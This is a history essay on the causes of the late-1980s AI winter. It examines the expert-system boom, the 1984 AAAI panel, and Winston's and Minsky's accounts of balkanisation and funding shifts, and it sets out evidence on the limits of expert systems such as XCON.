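# Why the AI Winter of the Late 1980s Happened

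## The AI boom of the 1980s and what declined after it

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. One began around 1987, chiefly in the United States and Britain, after a boom in which companies and governments had spent heavily on programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. Customers stopped buying, the main American military sponsor moved its computing money elsewhere, and company groups that had advertised their work as AI renamed it.

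People who lived through the collapse disagree about its cause. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for many years, blamed early commercialisation, changes in funding as the Cold War ended, and the division of research into communities that each worked on a single technique. Others blame the programs themselves or the arrival of cheaper computers. Judging between these views requires knowing what people were selling in the 1980s, who was buying it, and what declined afterwards.

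### Rules, shells and Lisp machines

Most of the AI sold during the boom was symbolic AI, in which programs represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules written by people. Early researchers had hoped for a general reasoning engine that could work on any collection of facts. But a program that searches for a way to reach its goal by trying out sequences of actions runs out of time and memory in any realistic setting, because there are too many possible sequences. By the end of the 1970s, much of the field had concluded that knowledge mattered more than reasoning power. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich counted this among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

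An expert system applies that lesson to one narrow job. It holds if-then rules that capture what a human specialist knows. A rule for a garage, to make up an example, might read:

> IF the engine turns over but does not start, AND there is fuel in the tank, THEN suspect the ignition.

A separate piece of software, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of the case. It links rules into chains when the conclusion of one satisfies the condition of another. Writing the rules was the job of "knowledge engineers", who interviewed the specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, they followed the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford used this method to build the early systems Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed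 blood infections. Feigenbaum held that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement.

The same group then extracted Mycin's reasoning software, without its medical rules, and named it Emycin. This was an expert-system shell, to which buyers added their own rules. Start-ups could sell such tools to a bank or an oil company without knowing anything about banking or oil, because the customer interviewed the experts and drafted the rules.

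The hardware counterpart was the Lisp machine, a costly workstation with a processor designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Two companies that made Lisp machines came out of MIT, and one of them, Symbolics, later collapsed. Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections, played almost no part in the boom. Rich's textbook covered them in two sentences, and Winston's didn't mention them.

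### Who paid

Companies sold packages of rules as substitutes for scarce and expensive people. They could point to XCON, an expert system that configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and seemed to save it money. *AI Emerges From the Shadows* (Shaw, 1983) reports Louis Robinson's statement that more than 20 AI companies had appeared in two years. Robinson had been executive director of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which held the field's main American conference.

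Academics founded many of these firms. Feigenbaum co-founded three, and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who designed XCON, founded the Carnegie Group. Peter Hart's career, which Haigh uses to illustrate the period, shows how funding led people to change jobs. Hart worked on robots at the Stanford Research Institute until the military funding ran out, became known for an expert system for geology, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 started an expert-system company with a former colleague. He remembered about one new venture appearing each week. Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments, Exxon and other large corporations also set up AI groups.

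Governments also funded AI, and fear of Japan led them to spend more. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national programme to build computers for reasoning with knowledge. Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as a threat to American industry, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and the largest funder of American AI research, responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme to build machine intelligence and apply it to military systems. DARPA justified the programme to Congress by its direct military uses. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and the European Community launched ESPRIT. MCC, an American industrial consortium with government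 backing, took on Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form that a program could reason with.

Public and private funding were hard to separate even then. For example, DARPA had funded the programming language McDermott used to write XCON.

The main dates are these:

- 1980: About 800 researchers met at Stanford for the first AAAI conference, by the count of Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *AAAI-86*.
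- 1982: Japan began the Fifth Generation project.
- 1983: DARPA launched Strategic Computing.
- 1984: A panel at the AAAI conference debated whether a collapse was coming.
- 1986: The AAAI trade show had 110 exhibitors on 80,000 square feet of floor, according to Stone (1987), in *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*.
- 1987: The market for Lisp machines broke. At the end of the year DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving land vehicle.
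- 1992: The Fifth Generation project ended.
- 1993: Strategic Computing ended.

Worry outlasted all of these programmes. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalled that from 1993 to 1995 the euphoria had gone and people in the field still feared a "winter".

### The 1984 panel

People were using the word "winter" before the AI winter began. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), published in *AI Magazine*, is the transcript of a panel that Drew McDermott of Yale chaired at the 1984 AAAI conference in Austin, Texas. McDermott opened by describing a "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field, then outlined a worst case for 1989. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to roll. The Fifth Generation project would make no progress, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and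 Texas Instruments and Schlumberger would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott added that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the theory then under debate that soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet. McDermott did not expect an AI winter to happen, even in a milder form.

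The transcript shows that Marvin Minsky, the co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was not on the panel, although a February 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the speakers as Minsky and Roger Schank. The speakers after Drew McDermott were Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, Ron Ohlander of DARPA (whose name is missing from the printed byline), Schank of Yale, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott. John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, commented briefly from the floor about workshops. The only mention of Minsky is Waldrop's reference to a seminar in New York State that both had attended that week. Minsky may well have given similar warnings elsewhere, but this panel is not evidence that he did.

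Schank, the gloomiest speaker on the panel, said that the press was irrelevant and the danger lay in big business. Large firms, he said, had set up AI groups when there were too few trained people to staff them. He predicted that the groups would disappoint and the firms' presidents would complain to the Defense Department, bypassing the people at DARPA who understood the work. Research would then suffer for failures that researchers had not caused. A common retelling also has the panel predicting that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then lead to funding cuts, which is nearly the reverse of what Schank said.

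John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would stop paying for research. They might be wrong about which tasks an AI system could do, how much training its builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or how often a finished system would err, but he argued that in each case they would end up better informed. As long as a fair share of the systems proved useful, he thought, people would assume that they would have better luck next time. A member of the audience was less sure, and pointed out that companies training staff from a book and a tutorial did have high hopes for what those staff would produce.

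Ohlander forecast a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and the expert-system companies "in the not too distant future", but expected government funding to hold steady or grow. Another questioner reminded him that DARPA had cut back speech research sharply in the 1970s, after a five-year programme that it judged a failure. Ohlander replied that the chances of the same thing happening again were "nil". Chandrasekaran expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble, but warned that AI would get the blame when people without the skill to analyse a body of knowledge tried to build expert systems. He also doubted that more rules and faster machines would be enough.

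Ohlander was right about what would happen to the companies, but not about the money. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the worst case was taking place "just as described", which slightly overstates the prediction's accuracy. The vehicle project stopped and people renamed their work, but Japan ran the Fifth Generation project for its ten years and never left computing. Not every start-up failed, either. AAAI (1993) recorded in the minutes of its March 1993 council meeting that the Carnegie Group, John McDermott's company, had offered $1,000 for a conference award.

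### Three declines

The speakers in Austin were arguing about whether trouble in one part of AI would spread to another, but most later accounts of the winter don't separate the parts. Researchers still use "AI winter" in several senses. In a discussion that became AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (2020), Oskar von Stryk listed three: overheated expectations cool, funding goes down, or progress is lacking. Another participant replied that people usually mean the drop in funding. For the late 1980s, it is useful to separate the fall of the market for AI products, the fall in research funding, and the slowing of progress towards general intelligence, because an explanation of one may not explain the others. For example, cheaper workstations could ruin a maker of Lisp machines without making anyone's research harder.

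Sales and company failures measure the market directly, but AAAI's accounts also indirectly reflect it, because the firms that sold shells and Lisp machines rented stands at its conference and their customers paid to attend its tutorials. The dollar figures below come from the 1987 accounts, which Clancey and Mazzetti printed in *AAAI News*, and the 1992 accounts, which AAAI published with its 1993 minutes.

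| Gross profit or loss from | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits | 380,086 | 11,093 |
| Tutorials | 594,434 | 87,283 |
| *AI Magazine* | 102,049 | −138,634 |
| Memberships | 319,208 | 306,285 |

AAAI's profit from exhibits fell by 97% in five years and its profit from tutorials by 85%. Profits swing more than sales do, so sales fell by less. In its minutes, the council said exhibit revenue had "plummeted" and blamed industry's turn to other areas. Membership had also been falling for two years. Between the two sets of accounts, AAAI raised its individual fee from $25 to $40 and still made slightly less from members, which is consistent with falling membership, though higher costs could explain part of it. Investments kept AAAI in profit in 1992. Buchanan, its treasurer in those years, recalled in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the expert-systems boom had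 raised attendance for long enough to bring in substantial income. The society had put some of that money into stocks and bonds.

Historians most readily cite conference attendance as an indicator of the decline. In *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached bottom only around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Two general conferences had once dominated, but by then the community had spread across about a dozen meetings on robots, neural networks, computer vision and other topics.

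Attendance did fall, but it is less certain that the decline began in 1986. AAAI's own conference was still growing after that year. Stone put the 1986 attendance at "some 5100", while Clancey and Mazzetti reported 5,588 paid attendees in 1988, a year after the Lisp-machine market collapsed, although the number of exhibitors had slipped from 110 to 96 by then. In the 1988 survey of occupations, research scientists made up 14% of attendees, and deans, professors and teachers another 8%. Managers were 13%, engineers 13.2%, and programmers and analysts 10.5%. When attendance at such a conference falls, the most likely reason is that companies have stopped sending staff, so the fall is better evidence about the market than about research.

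Printed mentions followed a similar pattern. Haigh used Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase occurs in a large body of English text. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily through the 1970s and spiked in the 1980s. Expert systems became so fashionable that by the late 1980s the phrase was as common as "artificial intelligence". Mentions of both fell steeply during the 1990s, with "expert systems" falling faster. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" was mentioned less than a third as often as at its peak, and the rate was still falling.

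The Ngram curve almost certainly exaggerates how much work stopped, because it tracks how often phrases were used, and people were changing what they called the work. Rule-based programs that firms had bought as expert systems in the 1980s reappeared in the 1990s as "business logic". Even at the height of the boom, a man from one of America's fifty largest companies said at the Austin panel that his group was trying to drop the term "AI".

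The natural measure of research funding is the budgets of the agencies that provided it, especially DARPA's. These budgets need careful reading, because an agency can move the same work to another heading or change the work it funds under an existing one. Haigh gives more general evidence that AI grants became harder to get once the subject was no longer fashionable, and that this reduced openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

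University teaching of AI did not decline along with funding. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other parts of computer science in large numbers. The subject's formal standing even rose. In 1968, the model curriculum of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer science, offered AI as an advanced elective. A 1988 task force made AI and robotics one of the discipline's nine core areas, and the detailed 1991 curriculum prescribed nine lecture hours on them for every student. Committees of this kind move slowly, so the rise may partly reflect enthusiasm from before the crash, and Haigh warns that universities did not always follow the recommendations. Still, a subject does not usually become compulsory when its field is in general collapse. The slump was also not worldwide. In South Korea, AI publications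 and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Haigh accepts that the AI winter that began in the late 1980s was real and says it lasted two decades. But he denies that there was a comparable one in the 1970s, which he describes as years of steady growth for AI research.

Financial records don't measure progress towards general intelligence, but one proxy is the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. AI researchers dominated its first ten years, and two more won it in 1994. From 1995 to 2010, no one won it for work in AI. Haigh takes this as a sign that the winter affected the awards as well. But prizes come long after the work they honour. The next award for AI, in 2011, went to Judea Pearl for work on reasoning with probabilities that Pearl had set out in a 1988 book. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 award for work on neural networks, and a paper Hinton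 co-wrote in 1986 had shown how to train networks with several layers. Some of the progress later honoured was therefore under way as the market failed. The gap in the prizes is better evidence of AI's standing with other computer scientists than of what its researchers were finding out.

Testimony also suggests that the field's problems began before the crash. Schank told the Austin audience that ten years earlier he had promised a colleague results within a decade, had not produced them, and now thought fifty years might be too few. He saw the hard problems multiplying while fewer people worked on them. A former student had told him that doomsday was already here, because the conference had no content. These are the impressions of two people at one meeting, but McDermott and colleagues recorded them in 1984, when new companies were still forming and DARPA's budget was still rising.

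## What Winston and Minsky said went wrong

Winston set out his explanation on 3 May 2011 at "Brains, Minds and Machines", the last of six symposia that MIT held for its 150th anniversary. The event also marked the launch of MIT's Intelligence Initiative, a new programme in AI, cognitive science and neuroscience, according to MIT News' *Of minds and machines*. InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines* includes a transcript of the opening panel. The psychologist Steven Pinker moderated, and gave six veterans about ten minutes each to describe how their fields began and which questions remained open. Minsky spoke second and Winston last.

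The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, one of the organisers, opened the event by saying that programs such as the chess player Deep Blue and the quiz player Watson matched people in narrow domains, but that none was intelligent. He wanted a new effort in curiosity-driven basic research. Winston's talk gave a history to go with that request.

Minsky ran out of time before assessing the previous twenty years of AI, so Winston jokingly offered to do it for him in "a simulation of Marvin", which he declared over as soon as he had announced it. His own view was milder. He said that many people would dispute that there had been no progress, but nobody would dispute that there could have been more. He added that "what went wrong went wrong in the '80s".

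### Business and the sponsors

Winston blamed business first. He said researchers had discovered that their technology was useful, which led to "a kind of commercial distraction, from which the field has never recovered". A few weeks earlier, in a talk on the history of AI that was part of InfiniteMIT's *Computation and the Transformation of Practically Everything*, he had described the early 1980s as a kind of bubble, with vast conferences where people tried to sell each other expert-system technology. He concluded that "you can't build a business around a technology" and that a business has to solve somebody's problem or give somebody a new toy.

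The claim is more plausible because the field had so few trained people. When a company hired one, or a professor founded a firm, the field lost a noticeable share of its working hours. If Winston was right, well-known researchers should have left their laboratories or turned to products in the early 1980s, and basic research should have declined as they did. His phrase "never recovered" also implies that the people, or at least their interest in basic questions, stayed away after the companies failed. If most of them were back at research by 1990, the move into business could explain some lost years in the 1980s but not the twenty slow years that followed.

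He also said that the Cold War ended in the same decade and that research sponsors lost interest in being "princes of science", which presumably meant picking good people and leaving them alone for years. Sponsors wanted short-term goals and demonstrations instead. In April he had tied the change to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, which helped to draw researchers towards applications and away from asking what kind of computation goes on in a human head.

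Winston's claim is about the terms of funding, so budget totals can't confirm or refute it. An agency could spend more on AI every year and still do the damage he described by shortening its grants and requiring a demonstration at the end of each. His claim needs evidence that the terms changed when the Cold War ended or soon after. Strategic Computing fits this timing poorly, because DARPA justified that programme to Congress by its military uses in 1983, while the Cold War was still going on.

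### Techniques in place of problems

Winston described as "insidious" what he called "the mechanistic Balkanization of the field", where a mechanism meant a technique. As AI matured in the 1980s, he said, it broke up into communities that were "coagulating around mechanisms rather than problems". Neural networks got their own conferences. So did genetic algorithms, which search for a solution by repeatedly recombining and altering candidates and keeping the better ones, and probabilistic inference, which assigns probabilities to beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. Winston argued that people who go to a conference about a technique tend to work on problems the technique can deal with and neglect the fundamental ones.

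Universities then began to put the same phrases in their job descriptions. Winston told the audience about a nightmare he had from serving on the search committee of MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science in about 1995. In the dream, Jesus applied for a professorship. The committee sent its standard letter, saying it was sorry that with over 400 applicants it could not interview anyone, and that it was not looking for a theologian this year anyway.

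Some examples from later in the talk suggest which problems such communities could neglect. People who are told that Sebastian kissed Erin can say at once that he touched her. Winston thought they did this by imagining the scene and reading off the answer, with no feeling of working through a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a cat with its mouth open under a leaking tap is drinking, although the scene looks nothing like a man raising a glass. A program that could handle both cases would need to combine language, vision and some knowledge of bodies and liquids. In a field that publishes and hires by technique, a young researcher who spent six years on such a program would have no obvious conference to send it to and no job advertisement to answer, while a colleague who made a neural network slightly better at something neural networks already did well would have both.

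This kind of harm is hard to notice because nobody has to make a bad decision for it to happen. Each community can report steady improvement on its chosen problems, while no community speaks up for the neglected ones. More money wouldn't help much, since it would go to what the communities were already doing.

In April Winston had put part of the blame on temperament. He praised David Marr, the MIT vision researcher who died in 1980, for insisting that researchers work out the computational problem first, then the constraints on a solution, and only then the algorithm and the hardware. But "we computer scientists love our gadgets", Winston said. When somebody invents a clever method such as boosting, which builds one good predictor out of many weak ones, computer scientists are tempted to look for problems to use it on.

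If balkanisation slowed AI down, the conferences devoted to particular techniques should date from the 1980s, before the slow years. Job advertisements should have started to name techniques at about the same time or a little later, and people in the new communities should have chosen narrower problems than earlier AI researchers did. The riskiest prediction is that the separate techniques should not have got far towards general intelligence on their own. If a community stuck to one technique for decades and then solved the broad problems with it, its narrow focus would look more like patience than the distraction Winston took it for.

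### Winston's remedy

Winston wanted researchers to start from a problem, and he proposed asking what separates humans from other primates. He drew on the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall, who held that modern humans lived alongside Neanderthals for about 100,000 years, making roughly the same stone tools and hardly improving them. Then, 50,000 or 60,000 years ago, something changed, probably in a small population in southern Africa. Chomsky had suggested that the change was a new ability to combine two concepts into a third, without limit and without damaging the original two. Winston added that a creature with this ability can describe events, then string the descriptions into stories, then blend old stories into new ones, which is at least a kind of creativity.

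In April he had called this the "strong story" hypothesis and demonstrated his students' program, Genesis, on the plot of *Macbeth*. Genesis took in a short English summary, inferred things it left unsaid, and looked for patterns across the whole story. Given the same text, one variant of the program attributed a killing to bad behaviour and another attributed it to the characters' situation.

Following Marr's order, researchers should describe a behaviour, state the computational problem behind it, propose a solution and build a system to test it. They would then find, to their "horror and amazement", that they had left things out, and repeat the process. At the end they should extract the principles. Winston's student compared those who skip this last step to the Romans, who could improve their catapults but could not understand them without Newton.

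Understanding stories is a good example of a problem that belonged to no single technique, but it makes a weaker case for the years before the split. Winston credited Schank with being the first to see its importance, in the 1970s. Schank's students worked on stories such as one in which two people order hamburgers in a restaurant, get angry and leave, and a reader infers that the food may never have come. Yet by 1984 Schank was telling the panel in Austin that the results he had promised ten years before had not arrived. Researchers had already tried starting from the problem of stories, and it had proved very hard. The comparison is a little unfair, since Winston reckoned that the computers of that era were about 10,000 times slower than his laptop.

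### Twenty slow years, and how the press told it

Winston was explaining one of the declines that followed the boom, the slowing of progress over the two decades up to 2011. He never mentioned an AI winter on the panel. He counted the change in sponsors' behaviour as one cause, but did not ask whether disappointing programs had contributed to it. In April he had called the same twenty years a golden age for applications, with AI techniques used in thousands of systems. He considered the period "a grey age" overall because understanding of human intelligence had grown slowly.

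His remark about bubbles is relevant to why the market fell, but he made it in the April talk as a lesson for people starting companies.

Press summaries left out most of this. The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), a digest of an article in *Technology Review*, says Winston blamed stagnation partly on "the decline in funding after the end of the Cold War", but he had spoken of "shifts in funding patterns". Figures showing that AI budgets held up after 1989 would refute the digest's version but not Winston's claim. The digest also says he blamed specialities such as neural networks, but omits his reason for thinking that specialities did harm. MIT's own news report left out his diagnosis altogether.

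Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* made a different mistake by presenting Winston as echoing Minsky's complaint that researchers had given up general questions for "over-specialization", such as work on neural networks and genetic algorithms. Reports like this are a likely source of the belief that the two men made the same argument that evening.

### What Minsky said

Minsky did not make that case on the panel. He mentioned neural networks only as the subject of his doctoral thesis and of a paper Freud wrote in 1895, and he did not mention genetic algorithms.

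Minsky complained about robots. Less than two months after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, he asked why nobody had a robot to send in and fix the reactors. He said robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". Students were now slaving over robots that played soccer, danced or made funny faces, he said, "and they're not making them smarter". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence* picked out his remark about the reactors as one of the gems of the evening.

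He also complained that researchers no longer had time for long-term problems. When he and McCarthy had summer jobs at Bell Labs in the early 1950s, someone told them not to work on any problem that would take less than thirty years. Now a young academic had to earn tenure in six or seven years, and even a five-year grant, once fairly standard, was very hard to get. Winston said something similar about sponsors, but Minsky gave different reasons. He attributed the long horizons of the 1950s to the country's prosperity and to companies so large that they were monopolies or behaved like them, and he did not mention the Cold War.

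Near the end, Pinker asked both Chomsky and Minsky about the turn towards learning from large amounts of statistical information, and he named neural networks and probabilistic models. Chomsky answered at length, and time ran out before Minsky could reply. Pinker closed by saying that the audience would be left with Winston's interpretation of what Minsky would have said.

Minsky had given his answer elsewhere, several times. The version closest to Winston's is three years older than the panel. Minsky (2008), in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, a symposium handout named after the talking computer in the film *2001*, wrote that progress in AI was rapid until around 1980. After that, most researchers concentrated on a single approach, and "the field split into specialties". He listed eight and gave each a fault:

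| Speciality | Minsky's complaint |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Poor at working out which step earned the reward |
| Rule-based systems | Scale up badly |
| Neural networks | Give no support for reflective thought |
| Statistical methods | Give no support for good abstractions |
| Formal logic | Too rigid to make use of analogies |
| Genetic programs | Cannot represent "negative" knowledge |
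| Baby machines (programs meant to learn as infants do) | Never reached high levels of thought |
| Insect-like robots | Never reached high levels of thought |

Minsky did not want researchers to drop any of these methods. He wrote that each worked well on some types of problem and badly on most others, and that the field needed to find out when and why. At a small meeting in 2002, he had sketched a chart to help with this, sorting problems by how many causes they had and how large an effect each cause had. Statistics suited problems with many small causes, such as telling skin from cloud in a photograph, where no single pixel matters much. Logic suited problems with a few causes in a delicate arrangement, such as checking a computer program, where one wrong bit can change the result. In a talk that The Understanding Group excerpted, he said "There's nothing wrong with neural networks", but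 that they solve only certain kinds of problem.

Minsky's more famous statements are harsher. Techdirt's *Where's HAL?* (2001) recommended a talk he gave to game developers, partly because he criticised genetic algorithms in it. In 2003 the press reported his remark that AI had been "brain-dead". *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), an article in *Wired*, reported his view that the most popular strategies of the 1980s had reached a dead end. He said that builders of expert systems had to start again for each new kind of problem because the systems never accumulated common-sense knowledge.

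Minsky thought the reporter had left out the important parts, and he posted a fuller version in an online discussion started by rick++ (2003), *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*. He wrote that neural networks and genetic programs had often solved interesting problems but could not examine what they had done and change their approach. Logical systems, he thought, were too precise to reason by analogy. He called robot-building "an epidemic that has infected almost every university" and said it had mostly wasted students' time. In his view, only Douglas Lenat, in his Cyc project, had worked intensely on representing common-sense knowledge.

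Attributing the balkanisation explanation to Minsky is sound if the source is his writings and not the panel. He said that the field had split, and when, and that sticking to single methods was a mistake. He did not describe Winston's mechanism of conferences and job advertisements, but he did propose one that could have a similar effect. In *PART VI. COMMON SENSE*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) proposed an "Investment Principle", which holds that a new technique gives worse results than a familiar one until its user becomes proficient with it, so its virtues are hard to appreciate. He thought this was why good new ways of representing knowledge spread slowly even among computer scientists. A researcher who had spent ten years on neural networks would have the same reason to continue with them, whether or not there was a separate conference for them.

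Minsky's and Winston's accounts match less closely on business. The 2008 handout says that a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for recognising a theory's deficiencies, whereas in AI "one conceals limitations, to keep one's Investors". Minsky's complaint is about candour, while Winston's was about where people spent their time. Minsky doesn't blame the end of the Cold War in any of these statements.

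The dates don't match well either. If rapid progress stopped around 1980, as Minsky said, it stopped before most of the AI companies existed and nearly a decade before the Berlin Wall fell. Winston could reply that he was explaining the years after 1990, and that a slowdown may start for one reason and continue for others. But anyone who combines their accounts has to choose a starting date, and if it is Minsky's, business and the end of the Cold War explain much less of the slowdown.

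### Two interested witnesses

Minsky and Winston both saw the events up close, and both had a stake in how people told the story. Minsky co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, and Winston directed it from 1972 to 1997, so the slow years began while he was director. They were not independent of each other either. In his handout, Minsky counts Winston among his "mentors", and both belonged to an MIT project to reconsider AI's founding assumptions, which MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence* described.

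Winston is most believable about business, because his criticism there applied to himself. Pinker introduced him as someone who had started a number of companies, and in April he had shown the audience his own company's software for assigning airport gates. When he said "we all discovered" that the technology was useful, he evidently included himself.

Balkanisation was a more convenient explanation for Winston because it let the leaders of symbolic AI blame the slow years on other people's narrowness, when those leaders had done much to decide who belonged in the field. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight people who wrote them held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had supervised the doctorates of three. Winston's textbook was the most widely adopted of the early ones, and it left out neural networks. Haigh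 writes that because the field had defined itself around symbols, work on neural networks continued under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Researchers whose work was left out of the main textbook had good reason to set up their own conference, so the split Winston deplored may have been partly a result of how his own side had run the field.

In April, Winston had listed Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning and the two-volume work on neural networks by James McClelland and David Rumelhart among five seminal works of the late 1980s, so he was not hostile to the techniques themselves. But he said of neural networks that the idea "seems to be" one that "comes around every 30 years or so", which suggests he did not see them as the future of the field. Poggio, introducing the same panel, was more positive. He counted academic research in machine learning, which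 had started to grow under the name of neural networks about 25 years earlier, among the main reasons for the successful applications of the previous five years.

Minsky's judgement of individual techniques deserves some caution too. In the 2005 draft he expected very large neural networks, and machines that accumulate huge libraries of statistical data, "to never develop much cleverness" unless somebody added higher, reflective levels. His reason was that they stored all their knowledge as numbers. That forecast has held up poorly. He may still have been right about the 1980s, but this forecast makes him a less reliable judge of which lines of work were dead ends.

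Minsky was more even-handed than Winston in choosing which techniques to criticize. On the panel, Winston named neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference, all alternatives to the symbolic work his laboratory was known for. He did not name rule-based expert systems, although they were as clear a case as any of a technique in search of problems. Minsky's list includes rule-based systems and formal logic alongside the newer methods. If rule-based systems scaled up as badly as he said, the companies that had bought them would have found that out too.

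## The view that expert systems could not deliver what was promised

Most retellings of the AI winter centre on a version of Minsky's complaint about rule-based systems. In these accounts, sellers and researchers promised programs that could stand in for scarce professionals. Companies bought them, found faults that were hard to fix, and stopped buying, and the whole field lost its reputation along with the product. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who wrote in 1986 that it seemed unfair to blame managers for "failing to sell a product that did not perform as promised".

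Expert systems had serious limits, and many of the people who described those limits had built such systems themselves. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a paper on what the 1980s can teach researchers about large language models, lists the main ones. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn, handled uncertain information badly, and were very expensive to build and maintain.

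### Where the programs fell short

Collecting the rules was slow because specialists can rarely state everything they know. In 1985 Siemens developers built SICONFEX, an expert system that set up the operating system of the company's process-control computers, mainly by dividing the main memory into four regions. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, reports that the human experts could supply about 200 rules, which covered three of the regions. The developers had to add many rules of thumb themselves. The experts' rules made up perhaps a tenth of the finished program, which was equivalent to several thousand rules.

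Specialists seem to be better at finding fault with an answer than at explaining how to reach one. John McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes how he built the program that became XCON. People spent five or six days teaching him to configure a VAX computer, and he read the two manuals repeatedly. After four months, the program had fewer than 200 rules about configuration and could handle only the simplest orders. He then showed its output to experts, who pointed out its mistakes, and in the next four months its knowledge of configuration almost tripled. This method works, but it takes up experts' time, which the program is supposed to save.

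A finished system could still fail badly just outside the cases its rules covered, a weakness that builders called brittleness. Suppose somebody describes a rusty car to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program will look for a disease that fits the reddish patches, because it has no rule that cars don't get diseases. A human dermatologist who knew nothing about cars would still realize that a car can't have a skin disease. *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account of the Cyc project, says that expert systems do not understand what they are for or how far their knowledge extends.

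An example in John McCarthy's 1984 essay, later put online (McCarthy, 1996), suggests that a few extra rules could not cure brittleness. If a user told Mycin, the Stanford program for blood infections, that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then. Programmers could add a rule about treating the diarrhoea, but they would have to foresee every such omission, whereas a physician starts out knowing that the aim is to keep the patient alive.

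McCarthy conceded that a physician using Mycin would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere to find out how. The program could therefore be useful, but only with a doctor watching it, which weakens the case for buying it to replace one. Senator adds that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved doctors little time.

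These programs also did not improve with use. If a physician overruled Mycin's bad advice, Mycin would still give the same advice to the next patient until a programmer changed its rules. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that the two main constraints on expert systems were brittleness and the labour of acquiring knowledge. They added that all large software had always been brittle and laborious to build. Expert systems differed in that their subject could change every month, as a computer maker's products did.

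### What XCON cost and what it saved

Digital Equipment Corporation sold VAX computers as collections of parts. Some orders left out an essential part or combined parts that would not work together, so technical editors had to check each order and write instructions for assembling it. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the editors had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate their work had failed.

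XCON took an order, added whatever was missing and drew diagrams that showed the technician where everything went. It did this one small decision at a time. One of its rules, which Neumann gives in English, amounts to this:

> IF the current task is assigning a power supply, AND a module of a certain type is at a known position in a cabinet, AND the cabinet has room for a power supply, AND none is available yet, AND the components' voltage and frequency are known, THEN add a power supply that matches them to the order.

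A typical order had about 90 components, and the program applied rules more than a thousand times to configure it. In late 1979 a team of six experts spent one to two hours on each of 50 test orders and found 12 errors in the program's knowledge. After McDermott's group corrected these, XCON configured all 50 orders correctly. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and that it saved $25 million a year. Digital later claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

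Its size grew as follows:

| Date | Rules | What the program covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 772 | One VAX model, 420 components | McDermott |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 systems made in the United States, and some other machines | Polit |
| 1988 | More than 6,200 | About 20,000 parts | Neumann |

Haigh says the first release had 480 rules, which is McDermott's count of the rules about configuration itself. Another 292 rules held more general knowledge that the program needed to use the configuration rules, for a total of 772. The growth to 6,200 rules was therefore about eightfold, and comparing 6,200 with 480 exaggerates it.

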